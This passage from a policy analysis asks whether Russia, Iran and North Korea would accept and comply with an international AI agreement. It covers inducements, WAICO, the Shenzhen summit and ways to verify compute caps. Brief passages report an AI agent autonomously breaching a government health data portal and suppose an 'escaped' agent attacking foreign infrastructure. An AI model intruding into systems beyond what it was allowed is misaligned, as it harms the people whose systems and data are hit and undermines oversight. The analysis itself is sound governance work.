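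The most obvious material benefit is computing power. Suppliers could ship AI chips to a country that joined, or sell it cloud access to data centres elsewhere. A government that leaves the agreement can keep the chips it has received, as North Korea kept everything it had built as a member of the NPT. A provider can cut off cloud access within minutes if a country cheats, but that makes it a weak inducement for governments that remember the suspension of fuel oil shipments to North Korea in 2002 or the American exit from the Iran deal in 2018.

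The IAEA has tried to solve a similar problem with reactor fuel. Since 2019 it has held a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member state can buy if politics disrupts its normal supply. Several governments could run a data centre in a neutral country on the same principle, so that none of them could shut out a participant alone. However, states with unresolved safeguards problems, which today include Iran, can't buy from the fuel reserve. American chip makers would also still need US government permission to supply such a data centre.

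Access to finished models is easier to make permanent, because nobody can take back a model's files once a developer has handed them over. But companies already publish some capable models for anyone to download, so the offer would be worth something only if the model were better than those. Governments would be least willing to share such a model.

Iran has asked for this kind of help. At a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, an Iranian official proposed a regional AI academy, a joint investment fund and a digital free zone, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. He also proposed regional rules to deter destructive military uses of AI against civilians.

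Russia presents itself as a supplier of AI. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Putin claimed that Russia had "global advantages" in AI, according to the Russian news agency Prime. McNamara thinks Russia is well behind, but the claim would still make it awkward for Russia to accept foreign help. Putin also offered to share Russian expertise with guarantees of sovereignty and data security, the newspaper Vedomosti reported. In July the Russian parliament passed a law creating a category of "sovereign" models, which a Russian company must develop at every stage and run only on Russian infrastructure, according to Kommersant. A government with that policy would probably find chips more tempting than an account with a foreign cloud company.

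Any offer of hardware to North Korea would also face a legal obstacle. A Security Council resolution of December 2017 bars other countries from selling it machinery and electrical equipment, in customs categories that include computers and chips. A lawful offer would therefore need the Council's approval, which any permanent member could veto.

### Sanctions relief

Sanctions relief was the main inducement in the 2015 deal with Iran, and all three states would still value it. But most of the sanctions on them are over nuclear weapons, the war in Ukraine and other disputes unrelated to AI. Western governments are unlikely to lift the sanctions they imposed over Ukraine, for example, in return for a promise about AI training runs. Relaxing export controls on AI chips would be a more natural offer, because those controls concern the same technology as the agreement.

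The Iran deal showed that sanctions relief is a fragile inducement when it depends on waivers that each president must keep signing. Many large European banks avoided Iran even while the waivers were in force, because they feared American penalties later. Relief written into American law would be more secure, but Congress could still repeal it, and few members would want to vote for it in the first place.

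AI monitoring makes the problem worse because a state can't take back information. When the United States reimposed sanctions, Iran could respond by enriching more uranium. A government that had declared its data centres and let inspectors count the chips could stop updating the declaration, but the other side would still know where the buildings were. A government considering an agreement would therefore have reason to ask for its benefits early, or to disclose its sites in stages as the benefits arrived.

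Iran and Russia both have doubts about Washington, but they have responded differently. In 2021 Iran demanded a guarantee that the United States would not leave the nuclear deal again. Putin said after the Shenzhen summit that he would rather have some agreements with Washington than none, even if they proved hard to carry out, according to the Russian magazine Profile. He blamed American inconsistency on the country's political checks and balances. Russia has less reason to worry than Iran, since a broken American promise is much less likely to lead to Russia being bombed.

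### Security assurances in Ukraine and Libya

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. In return, Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. The memorandum offered "assurances" and did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. If a dispute arose, the signatories only had to consult one another.

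Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Lavrov has argued that Russia's only obligation under the Budapest Memorandum was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the text plainly contains others. Of the three states, Russia has a record of giving security assurances as well as receiving them, and its record as a giver is very bad. That record would weaken any AI agreement in which Russia promised not to attack other members' data centres.

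Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Washington lifted most of its sanctions the following year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. No treaty obliged other countries to protect Libya or its government. When Gaddafi's forces moved to crush an uprising in 2011, the Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his army for seven months, and in October rebels captured and killed him.

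Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 bargain a trick to disarm Libya before invading it, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and shipped it to the West. Khamenei told Iranians to compare Libya's position with their own. In 2018 the American national security adviser, John Bolton, named Libya as the model for disarming North Korea, which angrily rejected the comparison. President Trump then said North Korea could expect Libya's fate if it did not make a deal, which must have reinforced its view that disarming was dangerous.

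Since the strikes of June 2025, Iran can cite its own experience as well as Libya's. Libya could be read as a warning against disarming, but Iran had not disarmed, and Israel attacked it while it was still negotiating with the United States. To Iranian officials, this made negotiating look dangerous too. The strikes also weaken any promise the United States makes alone, because Israel struck first and an American pledge would not bind it.

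### What refusal cost

Refusing to disarm has also harmed Iran and North Korea. Because Iran kept its enrichment programme, it faced years of sanctions and two bombing campaigns, the second of which killed Khamenei. The Security Council responded to North Korea's tests by banning about nine-tenths of the country's recorded exports.

Libya and Ukraine are also weaker evidence than they look that giving up weapons invites attack. Libya was years away from a bomb when it gave up its program, and many of its centrifuge parts were still in crates. A nuclear weapon might have kept NATO out in 2011, but it would not have prevented the uprising. Ukraine could not launch the warheads on its territory because Moscow held the codes, and keeping them would have meant losing Western aid while its economy was collapsing. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet weapons in exchange for the same assurances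 as Ukraine, signed on the same day in Budapest, and Russia has invaded neither.

North Korean officials could answer that their country has nuclear weapons and has not been attacked, while Iraq, Libya and Iran were all attacked when they had none. So few cases prove little, but a leader who fears for his life will act on them anyway.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. Libya and Ukraine gave up weapons, or the means to make them, that might have deterred an attack. No government now relies on a large training run to deter an invasion, so a state that accepted a cap on training would not be giving up a deterrent. That could change if military planners came to believe that advanced AI determines who wins wars. The lesson already applies to inspections, which could reveal targets to an attacker.

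### A pledge not to attack data centres

A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan could serve as a model. The two countries promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites covered, with coordinates. The exchanges have continued through several armed clashes.

This agreement has probably lasted in large part because each side can retaliate if the other breaks it. Iran and North Korea could not threaten American data centres on nearly the same scale. But American companies run data centres in Gulf states within range of Iranian missiles, so a mutual pledge between Washington and Tehran would not be completely one-sided.

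A pledge not to attack these states' computing sites would be most credible if every government likely to attack made it, including Israel in Iran's case, and if it covered sabotage and cyberattacks as well as bombs. It would have to deal with sites that serve both hospitals and armies, because the laws of war can make a building a lawful target if the military uses it. The leaders of Iran and North Korea worry more about an attack on themselves, and a promise to spare their computers would do little to ease that fear.

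### Equal status and a seat at the table

Equal status has mattered most to Russia, which revoked its ratification of the test ban to match Washington's position. Putin called the three-way format of the Shenzhen summit a success, according to Profile, although Russia is well behind the other two in AI.

North Korea wants other governments to recognize it as a nuclear-armed state, and they refuse. In 2025 its vice foreign minister accused South Korea of lacking "common sense" for not acknowledging that status (Regan 2025, *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*). An AI agreement could avoid the issue by admitting North Korea without mentioning its weapons. Both Koreas similarly joined the United Nations in 1991 without settling which was the legitimate government of the peninsula.

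UN secretary-general António Guterres told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The other members give up little by granting a state a seat, but the seat may be worth little to that state. Iran had a seat on the Joint Commission of the 2015 deal, where Western members could outvote it. If each member could block decisions instead, a state accused of cheating could protect itself, as Russia could have done on the INF Treaty's commission. One compromise would be to give every member a full vote on the rules but no vote on accusations against itself.

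Rules that bound American companies as tightly as Russian or Iranian ones would be a stronger form of equality. They would also require the biggest concession from the United States, because American companies carry out much of the training that a limit on compute would restrict. Russia and Iran would see an agreement that allowed inspections only in the weaker states as similar to the NPT, which has two classes of member.

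### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Russia and Iran have both joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which requires very little of them. China proposed WAICO in 2025 and will host it in Shanghai. Russia was one of 29 countries that signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Iran's ambassador to China signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Tehran Times mistakenly counts Iran among the original 29.

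North Korea does not seem to have joined the World AI Cooperation Organization. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* has the fullest list of the first 29 members. The website is mostly about cars, but its totals for Africa and Asia match the ones Reuters gave. Chinese state television named eight more countries that signed at the end of July. Neither list includes North Korea or the United States. According to Xinhua, there were 38 founding members by November, so the two lists are missing one.

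Officials describe the agreement as a framework for voluntary cooperation. Russia's digital ministry told Kommersant that it provides for exchanges of expertise, joint research, pilot projects and common approaches to assessing how safe and effective AI systems are. It does not oblige members to use any country's models, and it does not regulate technology transfer. The ministry said Russia would keep strengthening its "technological sovereignty" and hoped to promote Russian language models abroad. China Central Television reported that joining would not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agreement limits training or provides for inspections or penalties.

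WAICO's benefits match the inducements quite closely. Its first priority is training and joint research for developing countries, according to the Chinese broadcaster, and its members are supposed to treat one another as sovereign equals. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Russia also prefers to define the international order in terms of the Charter. Tehran Times stresses that membership carries no conditions about political systems or values. A government under Western sanctions gets some status and perhaps some help by joining, and gives up almost nothing.

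Even this modest agreement still needs ratification. China's foreign ministry announced on 9 November that China was the first to ratify it, so Russia and Iran had not yet done so.

Both states have accepted similar language elsewhere. They belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia. Its leaders have endorsed cooperation on AI applications "on a voluntary basis", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

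The three states have been less willing to support texts from other sponsors or on military subjects. None of them endorsed the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. Russia wanted to keep the subject in a smaller forum in Geneva that works by consensus, where it can block an outcome. The resolution set no limits on weapons, so Russia was objecting to the process.

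### AI at the Shenzhen summit

A week before Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, their governments were considering a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Moscow Times in *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). Negotiators had turned to the subject after two others, the war in Ukraine and North Korea's weapons, were largely dropped from the agenda. President Biden and Xi had set a precedent in November 2024 by agreeing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

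The summit's joint declaration has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks, according to Mediafax's *Declarație comună după întâlnirea trilaterală Trump*, which is based on the full text published by Xinhua. The Russian magazine Expert lists the same four points, citing the Kremlin's press service. Neither account mentions AI.

Putin said afterwards that the three leaders had discussed AI and broadly agreed that certain uses needed attention so that they did not threaten security, according to Prime. He did not say which uses, or what anyone had promised to do about them. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times. A week later, at an AI conference in Moscow, Putin instead emphasised that broad cooperation on using the technology, including in social services, had been a central topic at the wider Asia-Pacific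 summit in Shenzhen, Prime reported.

It is a little surprising that the declaration has no sentence on nuclear command, because the three governments would have given up little by including one. Leaders rarely want to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war, and two of the three countries had already accepted the principle that humans should keep that decision. The published accounts do not show whether anyone resisted the sentence. The negotiators may have run out of time, or left the subject for the dialogue on nuclear risks that the declaration promises.

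### The US–China channel

The most concrete recent arrangement on AI risks does not include Russia, Iran or North Korea. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a regular US–China dialogue on "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count and what the two governments would have to tell each other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

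Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA he thought a likely trigger for an agreement would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country on its own. Australia has already reported a cross-border case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told VOA he suspected that the summit's limited results were already close to the most that the relationship would allow.

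Russia would be the easiest of the three to add to such a channel, because it already has an agreement with the United States on warnings of missile launches. Iran and North Korea have no comparable agreement with the United States, but an escaped AI agent could attack their computers as easily as Australia's. If an American AI agent damaged an Iranian power station during a ceasefire, Iran would have good reason to suspect an attack, and a quick explanation could matter a great deal if Iran believed it.

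### Does signing now predict accepting limits later?

Russia's and Iran's membership of WAICO is weak evidence that they would accept limits on AI. Signing required almost nothing of them, so a government that intended to reject every limit would have signed just as readily. Downs and his colleagues described this problem for compliance with shallow treaties, and it applies equally to joining them.

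The nuclear record also suggests caution. North Korea was slow to accept the inspections that NPT membership required, and Iran signed the Additional Protocol but never ratified it. In both cases, the first signature was a poor guide to how the government would behave once it had obligations to meet.

The Cold War offers a more hopeful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on measures to prevent accidental nuclear war in 1971, a year before their first limits on long-range missiles. The early steps may have built habits that made the later ones easier. But the two superpowers had a parity that Russia, Iran and North Korea lack in AI, and they might have reached the later treaties anyway.

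WAICO could still become useful through its work on assessing the safety of AI systems. A treaty that stops training at some level of dangerous ability needs a test that all the parties accept, and WAICO, which includes Russia, Iran and China, could help develop one. The parties would first have to agree on what safety means. Russia's new law also requires models to respect "traditional spiritual and moral values", a requirement that American or European engineers are unlikely to include in a test for dangerous abilities such as cyber weapons.

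A commitment that required these governments to give something up would be stronger evidence. Russia could tell a foreign government where one of its large data centres is, or let outsiders test one of its models with a method Russia did not choose. Iran could offer to do the same in exchange for a specific easing of export controls. Even if Washington turned it down, such an offer would show more about their willingness to accept limits than another founding membership.

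## Whether their compliance with an AI agreement could be verified

If Russia, Iran or North Korea declared a data centre, inspectors could count the AI chips in it using existing methods. They could not yet reliably tell what the chips were computing, and they might never find a small site that the government had hidden. These gaps would matter less if the agreement capped only the very largest training runs, because that would be far easier to verify than a cap on modest ones.

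Three studies cover most of the proposed methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each method would take to develop. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, so they have some interest in showing that a halt could be verified. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford, assesses which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A verifier has to check that what a state declares about its computing is true, and that it has no undeclared large-scale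 computing. Nuclear inspectors have the same two tasks, and in Iraq they failed to detect undeclared nuclear activity.

The time estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart, apart from the five-year figure, which comes from the Oxford report. They describe how long development would take once governments begin work in earnest. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, and MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their findings still lists better protection against tampering as something engineers have to develop.

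| Method | What exists now | What it still needs | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Sales records and public estimates | Rules that make owners and factories report | Under 1 year |
| Chips that report their own location | Secret keys inside some chips | Keys that a government holding the chip can't extract | 2–4 years |
| Satellite search | Good results for the largest sites | A way to recognise small or disguised sites | Usable now for large sites |
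| On-site inspection | Practice from nuclear treaties | Permission to enter | Under 1 year |
| Checks on what chips compute | Privacy features in some chips, and designs on paper | Tamper-proof recorders and a data centre that both sides trust | 1–3 years to fit existing chips, 2–5 for new ones; five years should be enough for a full system |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Long experience in other fields | Protection for people who talk | Partly usable now |

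### Tracing chips from the factory

The supply chain for advanced chips is so narrow that tracing new ones would be mostly administrative. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter. Governments could station inspectors there, enter every chip in a shared register, and require an update whenever a chip changed hands.

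The chips already in use are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. That doesn't show which buildings the chips are in, and the data centres Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after more tracing.

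A register of AI chips would be least accurate about those resold to Russia or Iran in breach of American export controls, because the resellers have every reason to hide the buyer. It would also miss computing power that a government rents abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists two possible remedies, both still novel: audits of how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer, and short-notice requests that a buyer return particular chips. Suppliers and foreign governments could carry out much of this without permission from Moscow, Tehran or Pyongyang. The paper also suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement could adopt.

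A chip could also help to prove where it is. Servers at known places would send it a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in today's chips would be safe from a capable government with physical access to the chips.

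### Finding data centres from outside

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and their cooling equipment can reveal them. Researchers usually measure AI computing in units of the Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, and American buildings of that size very rarely have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

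Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s and do much worse below that. This threshold rests on one study, whose image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to establish a threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment would make the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, but they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

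Satellites can photograph data centres without a government's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents them as an independent check, because public information about data centres is often incomplete. A suspected government could close its airspace to aircraft, which could take sharper pictures, and withhold electricity records, which would reveal a large, steady load. An AI agreement would also need its own ban on interfering with satellites, since the one in New START has lapsed.

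Several sites can share a training run over a network, which makes searching for one enormous building less effective. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical at large scale, at a cost that a determined government would accept. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and is already too small for satellites to find reliably. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracing chips than into looking for buildings.

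### How small a hidden site matters

The search could become demanding under the strictest detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. The training cap is low by current standards. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute.

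An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Training runs waste some of that capacity while chips wait for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of it. For 1,000 chips, the speed is

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second,

and the time needed to reach the cap is

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

Sixteen chips would need about five years. The table extends the calculation to other sizes, counting about one kilowatt per chip.

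| H100-class chips | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Total possible in a year | What a satellite might show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 MW | About 5 years | 2 × 10^23 | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | About 10 months | 1.3 × 10^24 | At most a container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 1.3 × 10^25 | Cooling like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1.3 × 10^26 | Distinctive cooling, unless the owner disguises it |
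| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10^27 | A very large site |

A hidden site with about 80 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP within a year, so to enforce a cap at that level, the other parties would have to be able to find sites that small. Satellites can reliably detect only sites more than a hundred times larger. Eighty chips are also just one in every 250,000 worldwide, so ordinary errors in a chip register could hide many such sites. Verifying a cap this low would therefore depend on chip tracing and human sources, with satellites playing a minor part.

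Negotiators who set a low cap to be safe would make the agreement much harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose outright bans start between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Reaching 10^27 within a year would take nearly 80,000 H100s and about 80 megawatts, which is hard to hide even for a state that tries. A cap of about 10^26 is close to the lowest that could be checked by satellite, and then only if nobody disguised the site.

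These figures will also go out of date. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, developers could get the results of today's 10^24 run with about a ninth of the computing, which 16 chips could supply in less than seven months. They also cite an estimate that the energy efficiency of chips improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with the same computing power would need about a quarter of the electricity after three years, which would make it harder to spot.

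### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors would pick racks at random and compare the chips' identifying numbers with the register. They could then install cameras and watch the exits, as American inspectors did for missiles at Votkinsk. Chips are easy to check in bulk, whereas inspectors under New START could examine one missile per visit. If a government had secretly removed one chip in ten, a random check of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

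*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as ready for use, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Cameras would fill some of those gaps. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of a site's perimeter could be working in less than two years.

A data centre shutdown is the simplest thing to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. North Korea's 1994 reactor freeze worked in much the same way. But North Korea lost little electricity by idling its reactor at Yongbyon, while idling a data centre could deprive a country's companies and hospitals of services they rely on.

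Iran in particular would object to inspection because a list of data centres is also a list of targets. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which the parties could verify and monitor and the owner could then move to an undisclosed place. This might suit a government that fears air strikes, if engineers can find a way to keep monitoring a container without revealing its location. Scher and Thiergart more simply advise keeping AI chips out of sensitive military sites so that inspectors never need to enter one. That would also remove the military objection that North Korea raised in 1992.

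### Checking a calculation without seeing it

An inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether they are training a new model or running a finished one (inference). The code and data would show this, but they are among the most valuable secrets a company or an army has. Much of the research is therefore about how to prove what a chip did without revealing the code or data.

One fairly simple method is to limit the cables that connect chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model answering questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of about 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still answer questions, but the groups could hardly cooperate on a large training run. Inspectors would check the wiring and leave cameras to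 watch it, without seeing any code. However, the same limits would hamper models that handle images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could make the limits ineffective.

Harack and colleagues describe a more complete system, which would work roughly as follows:

1. A recorder at the data centre turns each piece of data into a short code, called a hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the data but changes if anyone alters it.
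2. The other side receives the hashes and later picks some of the calculations at random.
3. The owner sends the original data for those calculations to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. The hashes prove that the data are the same.
4. The neutral centre tests the calculations against the rules and reports only whether they passed.

The odds of catching a violation resemble those of New START's inspections, but computers can run many more checks. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 0.8 per cent of a year's computing. If each check covered an equal slice of the year's computing, about 380 random checks would give a 95 per cent chance of catching part of the run.

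Nobody has built such a system for use between hostile governments. Harack and colleagues think engineers could produce the recorders in as little as several months, and some chips already have features for computing on data that their owner cannot read. Scher and Thiergart expect the neutral data centre might need years of joint work. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya gives a draft design for a system that engineers could add to existing data centres, and he invites specialists to point out its flaws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's traffic as evidence of what it computed, but this method would not cover computers that a state never declared. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round both the chip-based and the recorder-based methods until researchers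 make substantial progress.

Trust in the equipment is a particular difficulty for these three states. American and Soviet inspectors could examine each other's neutron detectors, which were fairly simple. But Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Russia and Iran would suspect that American-designed chips contained hidden spying functions, and they have no comparable chips to offer instead. This favours recorders built from older, simpler components that engineers from both sides could produce together.

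### Insiders and intelligence

Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology, so governments could use them soonest. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A big training run involves many engineers, technicians and suppliers, which gives outsiders more chances to hear about it.

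Those chances would be poorer in these three countries than in most. A North Korean engineer who contacted a foreign inspector would endanger his family as well as himself. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds or thousands of specialists who could contribute to advanced AI or chip design, so that other governments could confirm that they were not working on a secret project. Iran would be very unlikely to supply a list of its specialists after Israel killed its nuclear scientists in their homes.

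Foreign intelligence agencies have a better record. They exposed Iran's Fordow plant and Russia's 9M729 missile, and Israeli agents took Iran's nuclear archive. But findings from secret sources are hard to share, as NATO's long delay over the 9M729 showed. A failed check in a neutral data centre would be much easier to share, because both sides would have agreed on the test in advance.

### Chips compared with uranium and missiles

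| | Uranium and plutonium | Missiles | AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Inspectors weigh it and allow for small losses | A few hundred large objects, each with a number | Over 20 million small objects with numbers |
| Hiding | Radiation and traces remain in a building | Launchers and bases are visible from space | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Civilian use | Mainly reactors, medicine and research | Space launches use similar rockets | The same chips serve banks, hospitals and armies |
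| Speed of change | The amount needed for a bomb changes slowly | A new type takes years to develop | The computing needed for a given ability may fall by two-thirds a year |
| Copying | Impossible | Needs a factory | Anyone with the files can copy a model |

In one respect, advanced AI chips are easier to track than uranium. Iran and North Korea both mine uranium and build their own centrifuges, so inspectors had to worry about new material from inside the country as well as from abroad. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a handful of foreign factories, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for them is not feasible today. Close monitoring of the supply chain could therefore show how much new computing power entered a country, apart from smuggled chips.

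Chips are least useful as evidence of past activity. Inspectors were able to date the plutonium from Yongbyon, but an ordinary chip keeps no record of the calculations it did last year. Unless a recorder was already running, inspectors who arrived afterwards would have to rely on company logs, electricity bills and the memories of staff.

The greatest difference is that, after a violation, it is harder to confirm that a state has given up a trained model than a missile. American inspectors who watched the Soviet Union destroy an SS-20 knew that the missile was gone. A trained model consists of files of numbers, called weights, and deleting one set doesn't show that no copies exist elsewhere. If an agreement also limited how states used a finished model, the other parties would have to know where every copy was. Scher and Thiergart see some hope in confining the weights to a few very secure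 data centres from the start, but they warn that security good enough to stop the most capable governments could take many years to achieve. Their warning concerns theft, but the government that owned the data centre might itself want to copy the weights, so the other parties would also have to monitor what left the building.

### Why a pledge on nuclear command is harder to check

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would restrict a government much less than a cap on training, but it is much harder to verify. A training run above the cap needs many chips, while software that recommended or ordered a launch might run on a few computers. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and their verification methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

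The computers used for nuclear command are also those a nuclear power would least want foreigners to see. Even if Russia admitted inspectors to a command bunker, they would learn only what the software did that day, and technicians could change it after the inspectors left. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and estimate that it would still be only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Their ratings mainly concern mobile weapons, but the political sensitivity that worries them is at least as great for nuclear command.

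A promise to keep humans in control can also be ambiguous. An officer who has five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in control but may have no real chance to question it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure a launch order could go out even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Decades later, outsiders still disagree about how much of it is automatic. Other governments would have to judge compliance from published doctrine, military exercises and defectors' accounts. Such evidence may be acceptable for a rule that leaders have their own reasons to keep, but it would reveal little about a leader who had decided to break it.

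### The four past failures applied to AI

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts methods by whether they need access to the suspected country, special hardware, or neither. This distinction is useful here because each past failure removed a different kind of evidence. No AI agreement has yet used these methods, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on how each method works.

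| Method | False declaration (North Korea) | Access ended (Iran) | Permitted system misused (INF) | Inspections suspended (New START) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracing | Yes, except for smuggled chips | Yes, for new imports | No | Yes, for new imports |
| Satellites | Large sites only | Large sites only | No | Large sites only |
| On-site inspection | Only at declared sites | No | Could check wiring, not calculations | No |
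| Checks on what chips compute | Only at declared sites | No | Yes, once developed | Only if the recorders keep running |
| Insiders and intelligence | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Suppose North Korea joined an agreement and declared too few chips, as it once declared too little plutonium. Supplier records would be the best test. If they showed that 3,000 chips had entered the country and inspectors found 2,000, the declaration would be false. But like the IAEA in 1992, the inspectors would know that something was missing but not where it was or what North Korea had done with it. If chips had been smuggled in, inspectors might not even know that they were missing. Recorders, however good, would not help, because nobody would have fitted them to undeclared chips.

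In the Iranian case, inspectors have a good count of the chips and then lose access after a political rupture. That count would stay useful for longer than the IAEA's knowledge of Iran's centrifuges did. Iran would have to import advanced chips, so the last count plus any known imports would give a rough upper bound on its computing power. Iran could still violate the agreement quickly. With 1,000 H100s, it could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, the equivalent of breakout time. To lengthen that to a year, as the 2015 deal did for uranium, an agreement would have to limit Iran to about 80 chips, or about 8,000 if the cap were 10^26 FLOP.

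Satellites would still show whether someone had bombed, enlarged or abandoned a large data centre, but not whether the owner had moved the chips first. Chips are easier to move than enriched uranium. After a war, other governments could well be looking for chips, as they are now looking for Iran's 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium.

The INF case is the hardest for outside observers. If a declared data centre trained a forbidden model under cover of permitted work, supplier records and satellite images would look the same as if it had complied. Limits on cables would make it harder to switch from permitted to forbidden work, and random checks on calculations could expose the switch, but these checks are among the methods that need the most development. They would also have to add up related training runs at different sites, since a state could otherwise split one forbidden run into several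 that were each under the cap.

If Russia suspended inspections under an AI agreement but promised to stay under the cap, as it did with New START, outsiders could again see large facilities but not what was inside them. A large breach would be easier to hide than hundreds of extra warheads, because a data centre can switch from permitted work to forbidden training without any change outside the building.

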